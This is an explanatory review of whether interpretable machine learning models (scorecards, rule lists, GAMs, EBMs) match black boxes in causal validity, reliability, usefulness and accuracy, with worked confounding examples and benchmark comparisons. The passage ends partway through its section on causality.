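# Do Interpretable Machine Learning Models Do Better on Causality, Reliability and Usefulness?

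## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Interpretable machine learning deals with models whose workings a person can follow. A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to past cases and that turns the inputs of a new case into a prediction. For example, it might use a patient's age and blood pressure to predict the chance of death within a month, or a borrower's debts to predict the chance of default on a loan. Some of these functions are short enough to write on an index card. Others, such as large neural networks and ensembles of thousands of decision trees, combine their inputs in so many steps that nobody can follow them directly, and researchers call these black boxes.

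Many researchers and some companies believe that a model people can understand is also more likely to track real causes, more dependable and more helpful to its users. Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020) write in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* that most models are black boxes, and that this obscurity makes them "unreliable and untrustworthy". The belief combines several claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

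### Models a person can read

The simplest interpretable model is a linear score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the scoring systems common in medicine and criminal justice as linear models with few terms and whole-number weights. The prediction depends on the sum b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …, where each z is an input and each b is its weight in points. For example, an invented score for the risk of a new arrest after release from prison might give one point for being under 25, one point for two or more earlier offences, and minus one for being over 40. A man of 22 with three earlier offences would score 2, and anyone could check the sum. People have built such scores by hand since at least 1928, when the Burgess model gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. An algorithm can now choose both the inputs and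 the points. One algorithm that Rudin describes searches the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the weights that minimise prediction error plus a penalty for every input used. On data about re-arrest, it returned five terms, each worth 1 or −1.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case determines the prediction. Rudin gives an example of a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida court data. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20. If not, it predicts an arrest for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can work through the list in their head and spot its oddities, such as the prediction for a person with two priors changing from "arrest" to "no arrest" on their 24th birthday. CORELS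 minimises the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, keeps the adding-up of a score but lets each input contribute through a curve:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome for a case with inputs x₁ to xₙ, b is a constant, and each f is a curve that gives the contribution of one input. The link function g adapts the sum to the kind of outcome. For a quantity such as a price, g leaves E[y] as it is. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, and g turns it into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). For example, if b is −2, age contributes 0.8 and working hours contribute 0.5, the log odds are −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 33%. *Missing Values and Imputation in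 Healthcare Data* (2023) points out that a person can plot each curve because it depends on only one input. The plots and the constant together are the whole model. Modellers usually shift each curve so that it averages zero over the population. Otherwise, they could add a constant to a curve and subtract it from b without changing any prediction.

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a GAM whose curves come from boosting, a method that adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presented the first implementation, from Microsoft. Training cycles through the inputs one at a time, in very small steps, so that their order does not matter. Each finished curve works as a lookup table. In one of the paper's examples, the curve for age rises markedly between 20 and 50. In another,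 a chart for a single person shows that capital gains contributed more than any other input. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which can be drawn as heat maps. A GAM with such pair terms is called a GA2M.

None of these forms guarantees that a person can follow the resulting model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes a model that someone can step through in reasonable time from a model whose separate parts each make sense, and from a training procedure with known behaviour. He notes that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be harder to step through than a compact neural network. Rudin does not think an all-purpose definition is possible, since what counts as readable depends on the field. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, treats interpretability as a matter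 of degree, relative to a particular person who looks only at the model. A workable definition, then, is that a model is interpretable if its own form lets a person follow how it turns inputs into a prediction. A GAM with twelve curves meets this definition, but one with four thousand probably does not.

### Post hoc explanations

The alternative is to train a black box first and then use a separate method to explain its output, which is called a post hoc explanation. One common method explains a single case by fitting a small linear model to the black box's outputs on similar cases. Another, for images, marks the pixels that the output is most sensitive to.

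*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well a model captures the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretable model has high descriptive accuracy more or less by construction, although its simplicity may reduce predictive accuracy on complex data. A post hoc method doesn't change the model's predictions, but the descriptive accuracy of its interpretation is in doubt.

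Rudin thinks this doubt cannot be removed. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be equivalent to the black box and could replace it. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a user cannot tell where. An explanation can also match the black box's outputs while misdescribing how it computes them. Suppose a black box predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data. A second model could imitate it fairly well with a rule about race, and a defendant would hear that the system flagged him because he is black, even though race was never an input. Leblanc accepts that explanations are approximations but concludes only that they work best on models that are already simple, where a reader can check the explanation against the model.

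*MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of machine learning in healthcare, uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably and lists decision trees beside post hoc methods. This usage is legitimate, but a benefit found for a readable decision tree is weak evidence that a heat map laid over a neural network has the same benefit, and vice versa.

### Causality, reliability and usefulness

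*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines causality in a model as the condition that the change the model predicts when someone alters an input will also occur in the real system. A model can predict very well and still fail this condition, usually because of a confounder, which is a variable that influences both an input and the outcome, so that the two are associated without one causing the other. In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate flu vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

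Invented numbers show how an association can have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Suppose that 20% of a population is frail, and that 80% of frail people and 20% of the others get the vaccine. The vaccine halves everyone's risk of catching flu, from 40% to 20% among the frail and from 4% to 2% among the rest. Half of the vaccinated are frail, so 11% of the vaccinated catch flu, against about 6% of the unvaccinated. A model with vaccination as its only input will therefore predict almost double the risk for vaccinated people. That prediction is correct for a stranger from this population, but it is not a reason to refuse the vaccine, which lowers each person's risk.

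To refuse or to vaccinate is an intervention: somebody sets a variable to a value from outside, where before they only observed it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes P(y | x) for the probability of y given that we see x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y given that we make x happen. If a single measured variable z confounds the two, then

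P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z), summed over the values of z.

The formula weights the risk within each group by the group's share of the whole population, not by its share of the vaccinated. In the example, vaccinating everybody gives a risk of 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%, and vaccinating nobody gives 11.2%. The calculation recovers the true effect, which the raw comparison hid, but it assumes that frailty is the only confounder. Pearl points out, for this same arrangement of three variables, that the data can neither confirm nor refute that assumption, so it has to come from knowledge of the subject.

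Pearl sorts questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association questions are about what seeing one thing reveals about another, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Intervention questions are about what will happen if someone acts, such as whether a headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions at the lower two levels, but the reverse is not true. Passive observation alone cannot answer intervention questions, however much data there is, and experiments alone cannot settle counterfactual ones, because nobody can go back and withhold the drug from the same patient.

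Pearl argues that ordinary machine learning belongs to the level of association, whatever quantity the training optimises, as long as that quantity is a property of the observed data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places supervised learning, the fitting of models to labelled cases, at this level. Scores, rule lists and GAMs are also supervised learning, so a curve in a GAM records association just as the inside of a neural network does, though the curve is easier to see.

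Some of the confusion about causality comes from the word "cause". Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* uses Tim Miller's definition of interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. Here "cause" means what produced the model's output, which can differ from what causes the outcome in the world. In the vaccine example, vaccination causes the model to predict a high risk, even though it prevents flu. Rudin also warns against confusing how a model works with how the world works. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish causal inference from interpretable machine learning, which in their view mostly describes non-causal relationships and can at best suggest which ones to test in an experiment.

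Reliability is continued good performance on new cases. Khattak and colleagues define it more narrowly, as satisfactory performance under unaltered operating conditions, and use "robustness" for performance when conditions change. For convenience, this report uses reliability to cover accuracy on new cases, performance under distribution shift (a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on), and robustness, meaning that small, irrelevant changes to an input barely change the prediction. A model may have one of these properties but lack another.

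Causality matters for reliability when the data distribution shifts. If the health service in the example starts to vaccinate everyone, the risk among the vaccinated falls from 11% to 5.6%, and the model that learned 11% now predicts about twice the true risk, although the vaccine works as before. Pearl argues more generally that one cannot tell from associations which mechanisms a change in the environment has affected, so robustness to such changes requires a causal model.

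Usefulness means a measurable gain for the people who use a model, such as better decisions or errors found sooner. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes the same standard, asking whether explanations improve people's decisions, speed or reliance on the model's outputs. It adds that prior work shows no reliable improvement. By this standard, an explanation is not useful if it only makes users feel that they understand the model.

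### Where the claim comes from

Lipton reviewed the literature and found that people wanted interpretability for trust, clues to causes, transfer to unfamiliar situations, information for human decision-makers, and fair and ethical decisions. In his account, these goals all reflect a gap between the score that training optimises and what matters when the model is used. People ask for an interpretation when they want something they cannot express as a number to maximise.

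Lipton doubted that one property could serve all of these ends. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. If the aim is to find causes, a readable model may suggest hypotheses, but unobserved variables may explain any association in it. Readability also doesn't protect a model from manipulation. The credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression partly because people can interpret it, yet borrowers can still raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming any better able to repay. Rudin replies to such examples that a score people can game was probably badly designed. Lipton did grant that linear models seem to have a better track record in the study of the natural world, but said he knew of no theoretical reason why this must be so.

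Doshi-Velez and Kim were more hopeful, and more careful than many who cite them. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they say the need for it comes from "incompleteness", meaning that some part of the problem has not been specified. This excludes uncertainty that engineers can quantify and reason about, such as the error in a missile's estimated position. A clinical system is incomplete in their sense if it optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will take the pills, and so is any list of test scenarios for a complex machine. Explanations help make the effects of these gaps visible. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim that interpretability can help people judge qualitatively whether a system has properties such as reliability, robustness, causality and usability. For example, an explanation that makes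 sense but does not fit the known causal structure is a warning. They do not claim that interpretable systems have these properties. They also say that some kinds of system do not need to be interpretable, including postal code sorting, where errors have minor consequences, and aircraft collision avoidance, which people trust without explanations because it has been validated over a long time.

Rudin turned this into a recommendation that developers stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead for high-stakes decisions. Her main reason is that an interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. Some of her other reasons are practical and concern COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to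 estimate the risk of re-arrest. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who could see the formula would know to add it. It also needs more than 130 entries, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain at least one error. A simpler model would reduce these errors because it has fewer inputs, but a black box with three inputs would have the same benefit.

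She again set out the limits of her position in a 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. She says black boxes are fine where mistakes do not matter much, or where a person corrects the output afterwards, as with the outlines of organs in medical images.

Later surveys listed these arguments. Khattak and colleagues give trust, reliability and robustness, privacy and security, fairness, better understanding, and causality as reasons for interpretability, with a sentence or two on each. On reliability, they write that interpretability can help in auditing models, "further increasing model reliability". They give the step from auditing to greater reliability only half a sentence, though an audit by itself does not change a model. Companies link interpretability and reliability even more closely. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, writes for Guide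 Labs, a firm that builds language models meant to be readable from the start, and says the firm designs its systems to satisfy reliability and interpretability together.

### Three readings of the claim

These statements support three readings, and it helps to give each a name.

The *tendency* reading is that interpretable models have the good properties more often than black boxes do. Moraffah and colleagues imply this when they argue that black boxes are unreliable because they are opaque. If this reading is right, interpretable models will tend to do better even when nobody looks at them.

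The *checking* reading is that interpretability lets people find out whether a model has the properties. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold this view. It can be true even if interpretable models are no better on average, since a check may well show that a model lacks the properties.

On the *production* reading, interpretability brings about the properties, because people who can read a model repair it or use it better. Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The large gains came when the team read the models, corrected the data and discovered false assumptions about how the data arose. In the AIhub interview, she recalls that the black-box model she tried first produced repair recommendations that made no sense, and that the power engineers could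 help only once she showed them simple models.

Each reading calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Reading | Causality | Reliability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency | Compare the effects each kind of model predicts with the results of experiments | Train both kinds on the same data and score them on new, shifted and slightly altered cases | Compare the decisions of people who receive one kind of model or the other |
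| Checking | Ask experts which learned associations are confounded, in cases with a known answer | Plant faults in models and count the faults readers find, along with their false alarms | See whether users can tell which predictions to overrule |
| Production | Let a team revise a model after reading it, then compare its predicted effects with experiments again | Give teams the same data and either readable or unreadable models, then test the finished products | Hold the model's accuracy fixed and measure whether reading it improves decisions |

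Evidence for the tendency reading is the easiest to collect because it needs only data and computers. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared a new additive model with LightGBM, a strong black-box model made of boosted trees, on data that differed from the training data. The additive model did better, and they attribute this to its additive structure. If they are right, the benefit comes from a restriction on what the model can fit, which also happens to make the model readable. An equally restricted model with unlabelled inputs would perform just as well on such data, even though nobody could understand it.

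The checking reading requires that what an expert sees in a model is not an accident of sampling. An expert who approves a curve that would have looked different with another sample of patients has not met this condition. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting the weights of a sparse model if small changes to the data change which inputs it uses. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested this kind of stability in a large study of tabular data and concluded that interpretability alone does not warrant trust. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which defends interpretation as a way to evaluate models, also requires robustness, because without it several interpretations may fit the same behaviour and lead to different verdicts.

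The production reading has the most appealing stories but is the hardest to test. In the grid project, the readable model was one contributor along with patient engineers and a great deal of data cleaning. Rudin reports that the most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models built in this way, which supports her view. But any algorithm can use the repaired data, so finding out whether the readable model was still needed at the end would require training a black box on the same data. If the black box did as well as the sparse model, interpretability would have been valuable for finding the faults but unnecessary in the final model.

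A single work can also make the readings hard to separate. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, says that interpretable models are much easier to troubleshoot (checking) and to use in practice (production), and that when the data change, problems arise if users cannot troubleshoot a model in real time. It leaves the question of how robustness interacts with interpretability to future work. A reader could conclude that interpretable models are more robust to changes in the data, which is the tendency reading, but the passage does not assert this.

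Leblanc objects most directly to this whole family of claims. He writes that interpretability does not imply reliability, robustness or trustworthiness, and that it yields "clarity, not a guarantee". His fullest example is fairness. A lender can leave race out of a model, and a reader can confirm this, but other inputs may carry the same information through relationships that the reader does not know about. Knowing exactly how the model handles those inputs is not enough to certify it as fair, so researchers mostly demonstrate fairness with statistics. Interpretability does not guarantee causality either. The vaccine model with one input is as readable as a model can be, yet it gets the direction of the effect wrong. Readers could also see the points that Burgess assigned to recent immigrants.

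The objection is logically correct, and it refutes any claim that readability guarantees some further property. It does not refute a claim about frequency, just as the existence of healthy old smokers does not show that smoking is safe. Leblanc accepts part of both the tendency reading and the checking reading. He cites findings that simpler predictors tend to withstand adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool the model) better, which is the tendency reading for one kind of robustness. He also accepts that understanding a predictor and its training gives insight into its weaknesses, which is the checking reading. He rejects the inference that a model is dependable because it is readable. A hospital whose risk score fits on one page still has to measure how the score performs before calling it dependable.

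## Do interpretable models predict as accurately as black boxes?

The comparison should start with accuracy on new cases, which is one part of reliability. A less accurate model needs other benefits to make up for its extra errors. Suppose a readable score misjudges 22% of patients and a black box misjudges 17%. A hospital that uses the readable score on 100,000 patients makes 5,000 more errors, and its staff must catch at least that many by reading the score to make up the difference. If the two models are equally accurate, even a small benefit from readability justifies choosing the readable one. Researchers dispute whether interpretability reduces accuracy, and the answer determines how large the other benefits need to be.

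### Rudin's argument

In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, an early version of her essay, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US military, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. The chart's axes have no units, and its curve isn't based on data.

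Rudin argues that once an analyst has cleaned and prepared data with meaningful columns, such as age or the number of earlier offences, simple classifiers such as logistic regression often do about as well as boosted trees or neural networks. She adds that analysts on real projects can keep improving the dataset. As in the New York grid project, interpreting the model and correcting the data can improve accuracy more than switching algorithms. Rudin concludes that interpretable models need not be less accurate. She allows that some high-stakes problem may require a black box, but says she has not encountered one.

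Rudin's best-known example is weaker evidence than it seems. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule CORELS list has about the same rates of true and false positives and negatives as the proprietary COMPAS score. But by Rudin's account, experts designed COMPAS from surveys without any standard learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. COMPAS may therefore be far less accurate than the best possible black box. Other studies she cites are better evidence, because they found that standard and interpretable learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well under many definitions of re-arrest.

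### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin and her collaborators have since offered a reason to expect such ties. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the error of a model f, and f* the model in F with the lowest error. The Rashomon set is

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

where ε is a small margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model errs on 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, every model that errs on 21% or fewer belongs to the set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime, and models in the set can likewise tell different stories about the data.

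A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. If one in a thousand models in F is simple enough to read, and a Rashomon set of 10,000 models were drawn at random from F, the chance that it contains no readable model would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), use a condition on distances instead of a random draw. If every model in F has a simple model within a certain distance, and the Rashomon set includes every model within that distance of at least one of its members, then the set must include a simple model.

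Semenova, Rudin and colleagues later argued, in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), that noisy data make these sets larger relative to the class. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose chance flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ. A model that would err on a share e of the clean outcomes now errs on

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

of the noisy ones. Take a complex model with a clean error of 5% and a simple one with 10%. When ρ is 30%, their errors become 32% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from five points to two. With ε at three points, the simple model was outside the Rashomon set before the noise and is inside it now. The paper adds a step about how analysts behave. Noise makes complex models overfit, analysts notice this when they validate, and they switch to a simpler class, in which a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best. Re-arrest, loan default and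 illness are all noisy in this sense, because people with identical records often meet different fates.

The argument makes accurate simple models likely under assumptions that can fail. Simple models may be systematically inaccurate. For example, if the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, a GAM without pair terms can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, however much data it has. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes more generally that GAMs lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate. Even when an accurate simple model exists, algorithms may fail to find it in reasonable time. If the margin ε is one percentage point, the hospital with 100,000 patients also accepts up to 1,000 extra errors.

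The limit that matters most in practice is that the Rashomon set compares models only with f*, the best model in F. A simple model can be well inside the set and still perform much worse than a black box outside F. Measuring that gap on a given dataset requires training the strongest available black box. Rudin herself accepts this use of black boxes as a baseline.

### How the gap depends on the readable model

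*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. The remaining gap can still be noticeable. If predictive power means the reduction in error compared with guessing, and a complex model cuts the error from 30% to 10%, a simple model with 90% of its power is wrong in 12% of cases, a fifth more than the complex model.

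Additive models closed much of this gap. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tested nine GAM algorithms, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on ten datasets with between 500 and 250,000 rows. Two versions of the EBM shared the top places with XGBoost. In *GAM(E) Changer or Not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), who had not invented any of the models, compared five additive models with six common ones on 12 datasets, mostly at default settings. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), from the same group, tuned and compared seven GAM variants and seven common models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They found "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This refutes the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but a black box could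 still win on many particular datasets.

Plain linear models and single decision trees do much worse on some data. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports macro F1 on seven datasets. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model raises false alarms or misses cases. Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, so a model that ignores rare classes scores badly.

| Dataset and task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
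|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-g: credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Adult: high or low income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spambase: spam or not | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Churn: will a customer leave | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Gesture: phase of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Covertype: type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Car: how acceptable a car is | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

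On credit risk and income, where outcomes are noisy and columns are meaningful, logistic regression trails XGBoost by only 1.5 and 3.3 points, much as Rudin predicts. It is much less accurate than XGBoost on the last three rows. The Car data have no noise, because they list every combination of six attributes with the verdict that a hand-written decision model gives for each. The rules in that model combine attributes, so a tree predicts the verdicts much better than a weighted sum does. The choice of interpretable model can therefore affect accuracy more than the choice between an interpretable model and a black box.

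Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and conclude that interpretable models are inaccurate. She would object to the table, and she would be partly right, because Elhadri and colleagues include no EBM, a more recent interpretable model. Their own model, a neural network that ends in a weighted sum of features with short rules attached, comes close to XGBoost on Gesture and Car, but its interpretability is doubtful. Each prediction on Covertype uses 115 active features on average, and the rules listed for the income data fit only 24% to 82% of the cases that strongly activate the corresponding feature.

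Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran the largest comparison among interpretable methods. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a quantity, and seven on 79 two-class classification datasets. They trained, tuned and tested each method on four different splits of each dataset, which took more than 700,000 training runs. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, predicted best, and plain linear models were near the bottom. In classification, EBMs had a slight edge, naive Bayes did poorly, and the other methods' results overlapped so much that no ranking held from one dataset to the next.

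The study did not test any black-box models, so it cannot show that interpretable models match their accuracy. It does show that accuracy and readability can trade off among interpretable models. Adding powers and products of the inputs to a linear model made it more accurate but gave readers many more terms to take in. Symbolic regression became less competitive as the datasets grew, apparently because its selection rule kept the formulas short when longer ones would have captured finer patterns. By contrast, GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse decision tree, produced far smaller trees than the ordinary method and predicted almost as well.

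GOSDT produced those small trees, but it took about a hundred times as long to train as the ordinary tree algorithm. Billa and colleagues call this kind of slowdown an "interpretability tax". More flexible methods, including EBMs, also needed ten to a hundred times the computation of simple baselines. For most users the extra time is small in absolute terms, since every final model in the study had to finish within 300 seconds on one processor core. It would matter more to someone who retrains a model every few minutes or has millions of rows.

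### Are EBMs as accurate as black boxes?

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are the strongest general candidate for matching black-box accuracy. *Explainable Boosting Machine*, in the documentation for Microsoft's InterpretML software, describes them as "often as accurate as state-of-the-art blackbox models", naming random forests and boosted trees as the comparison.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) mainly introduces the authors' own model, but it also compares several methods on four collections of classification datasets, with 386 evaluations in total. The table gives the average percentage of cases each method classified correctly. CatBoost and XGBoost are boosted trees, and TabICLv2 is one of the newer models discussed below.

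| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The comparison with boosted trees supports Microsoft's claim in three of the four collections, where the EBM is within a point of CatBoost and narrowly ahead in one. It is two points behind on TALENT, the largest collection. The EBM does worse in regression, where its typical error on 119 datasets was 0.60 of the outcome's standard deviation, compared with 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.70 for a linear model.

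These figures may overstate how well the EBM compares with more flexible models, because Eisenberg and colleagues trained every model on at most 1,600 rows. Flexibility helps less with so few cases, since complicated patterns are hard to learn from them. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) used whole datasets with up to 250,000 training rows. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. They rejected duplicates, data with quality problems and data generated from a fixed function; the last criterion would exclude Car. They tried 200 random settings for most models, and the EBM's developers supplied its range of settings.

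TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system from chess. A gap of 400 points means that the higher-rated model should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ranking as of October 2026, with 99 entries. The tuned and ensembled versions of three boosted-tree programs, LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost, are all in the top 36, and no version of the EBM is. A low rank need not mean a large loss of accuracy, because Elo counts every win the same, whatever the margin. If LightGBM led the EBM by 240 Elo points, for example, it should win on about 80% of datasets, but the EBM could still be less than one percentage point behind in accuracy on average. That difference might matter to a bank with millions of loans, but a clinic with a few hundred patients could not detect it.

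### What tabular foundation models changed

For years, boosted trees were the leading black-box models for tabular data. Since 2025, tabular foundation models have increasingly taken that place. These are neural networks that developers train once on a huge number of datasets, often synthetic ones. An analyst gives the network the labelled rows of a new dataset and the rows to predict, and it outputs predictions without further training. Erickson and colleagues found in 2025 that such models dominated on small datasets.

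The lead has grown quickly. In the October 2026 ranking that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, foundation models hold the first ten places. Kumo-Tabular is first with a rating of 1957, and tuned and ensembled LightGBM is 25th with 1410, so Kumo-Tabular should beat LightGBM on about 96% of datasets. On BeyondArena, a harder collection of 142 datasets, the best version of a linear model ranks near the bottom, though above a random forest with default settings. It beats the average competitor on only a quarter of the datasets.

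Foundation models have raised the accuracy of f*, the best model in the Rashomon argument, so many readable models that were once close to it no longer are. In the tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, the EBM trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. On TALENT, the EBM gets 22.1% of cases wrong and TabICLv2 gets 17.0% wrong, so the EBM makes 30% more errors. TabICLv2 is only 16th in the October ranking, so the EBM is probably even further behind the current leaders. Microsoft's claim was reasonable for the black boxes it names, but those are no longer the state of the art.

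Several groups have tried to build readable models that match the accuracy of a foundation model. Eisenberg and colleagues first fit one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, they then find the 400 training rows that the foundation model represents as most similar, and fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models' outputs. This method trails TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average and beats CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations.

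A reader of such a model can see how the inputs add up for one case, but not why the network chose those 400 rows. An input with a weight of zero may still have influenced that choice. Only the first linear model can be read once and applied to every case. On ten datasets, it classified 76.1% of cases correctly by itself, compared with 89.9% with the correction for each case. On these datasets, at least, most of the method's accuracy gain over a plain linear model depends on the network's choice of rows, which a reader cannot follow.

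In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) present KernelICL, which makes every prediction a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, so a doctor could look up the patients behind a risk estimate. They report that it is about as accurate as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. When Eisenberg and colleagues ran it on the 181 TALENT datasets, it reached about 80.5%, better than the EBM but 2.5 points behind TabICLv2. Again, the network determines which past cases count as similar, and how it does so stays hidden. Miftachov and colleagues also describe an older system, GAMformer, in which a foundation model outputs the curves of a GAM in a single pass. The resulting GAM would be as readable as any other, but it would have the same limits on interactions.

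### Images and text

Rudin's argument depends on the data having meaningful columns, and a photograph has none. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a GAM would need a curve for each. One curve might describe how the redness of the pixel in row 90, column 41 affects the chance that the picture shows a cat. If the cat moves slightly to the left, the same curve applies to a different part of the cat.

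Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* goes further and asserts that interpretable models can solve even the hardest vision benchmarks. These models are neural networks with a readable final stage. One kind compares parts of a new image with parts of stored examples. Another, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. In both kinds, an ordinary network still turns pixels into similarities or concepts, and a person cannot follow that stage. So even if the assertion is right, these models are less interpretable than a scorecard or an EBM. The assertion also comes from researchers who develop such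 models, and vision appears to lack a neutral comparison of interpretable and black-box models on the scale of TabArena.

Text is an intermediate case, because individual words have meanings that individual pixels lack. The Spambase dataset, in the table from Elhadri and colleagues, describes each email by the frequency of certain words and characters and by its runs of capital letters. With these inputs, logistic regression scores modestly lower than XGBoost (0.921 against 0.957), and anyone can read the weight it gives each word. But word counts discard order, so they are identical for "the drug helped, the surgery did not" and "the surgery helped, the drug did not". No model given only the counts can determine which treatment worked.

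## Do interpretable models show what causes what?

As the flu vaccine example showed, a model can be readable and still be wrong about causes. A second example shows what happens when an analyst tries to correct such a model by adding inputs. Suppose that Z influences both X and Y, while X has no effect on Y:

X = Z + noise

Y = Z + noise

For example, Z could be the day's heat, X ice cream sales, and Y drownings. Z and the two noise terms are independent of one another, and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

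An analyst who has records of only X and Y fits a linear model. Its slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1, because X and Y have only Z in common, and the variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2. So the model predicts that Y is 0.5 times X, which is very easy to read. This prediction is correct, because drownings are on average 1 unit above their mean when ice cream sales are 2 units above theirs, but banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings.

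Suppose the analyst adds W = Z + noise, the reading of a cheap thermometer. The least-squares weights a (for X) and b (for W) satisfy 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, so each is 1/3. Adding more thermometers would shrink the weight on X further, to 1/11 with nine thermometers, but it would reach 0 only if the analyst included Z itself.

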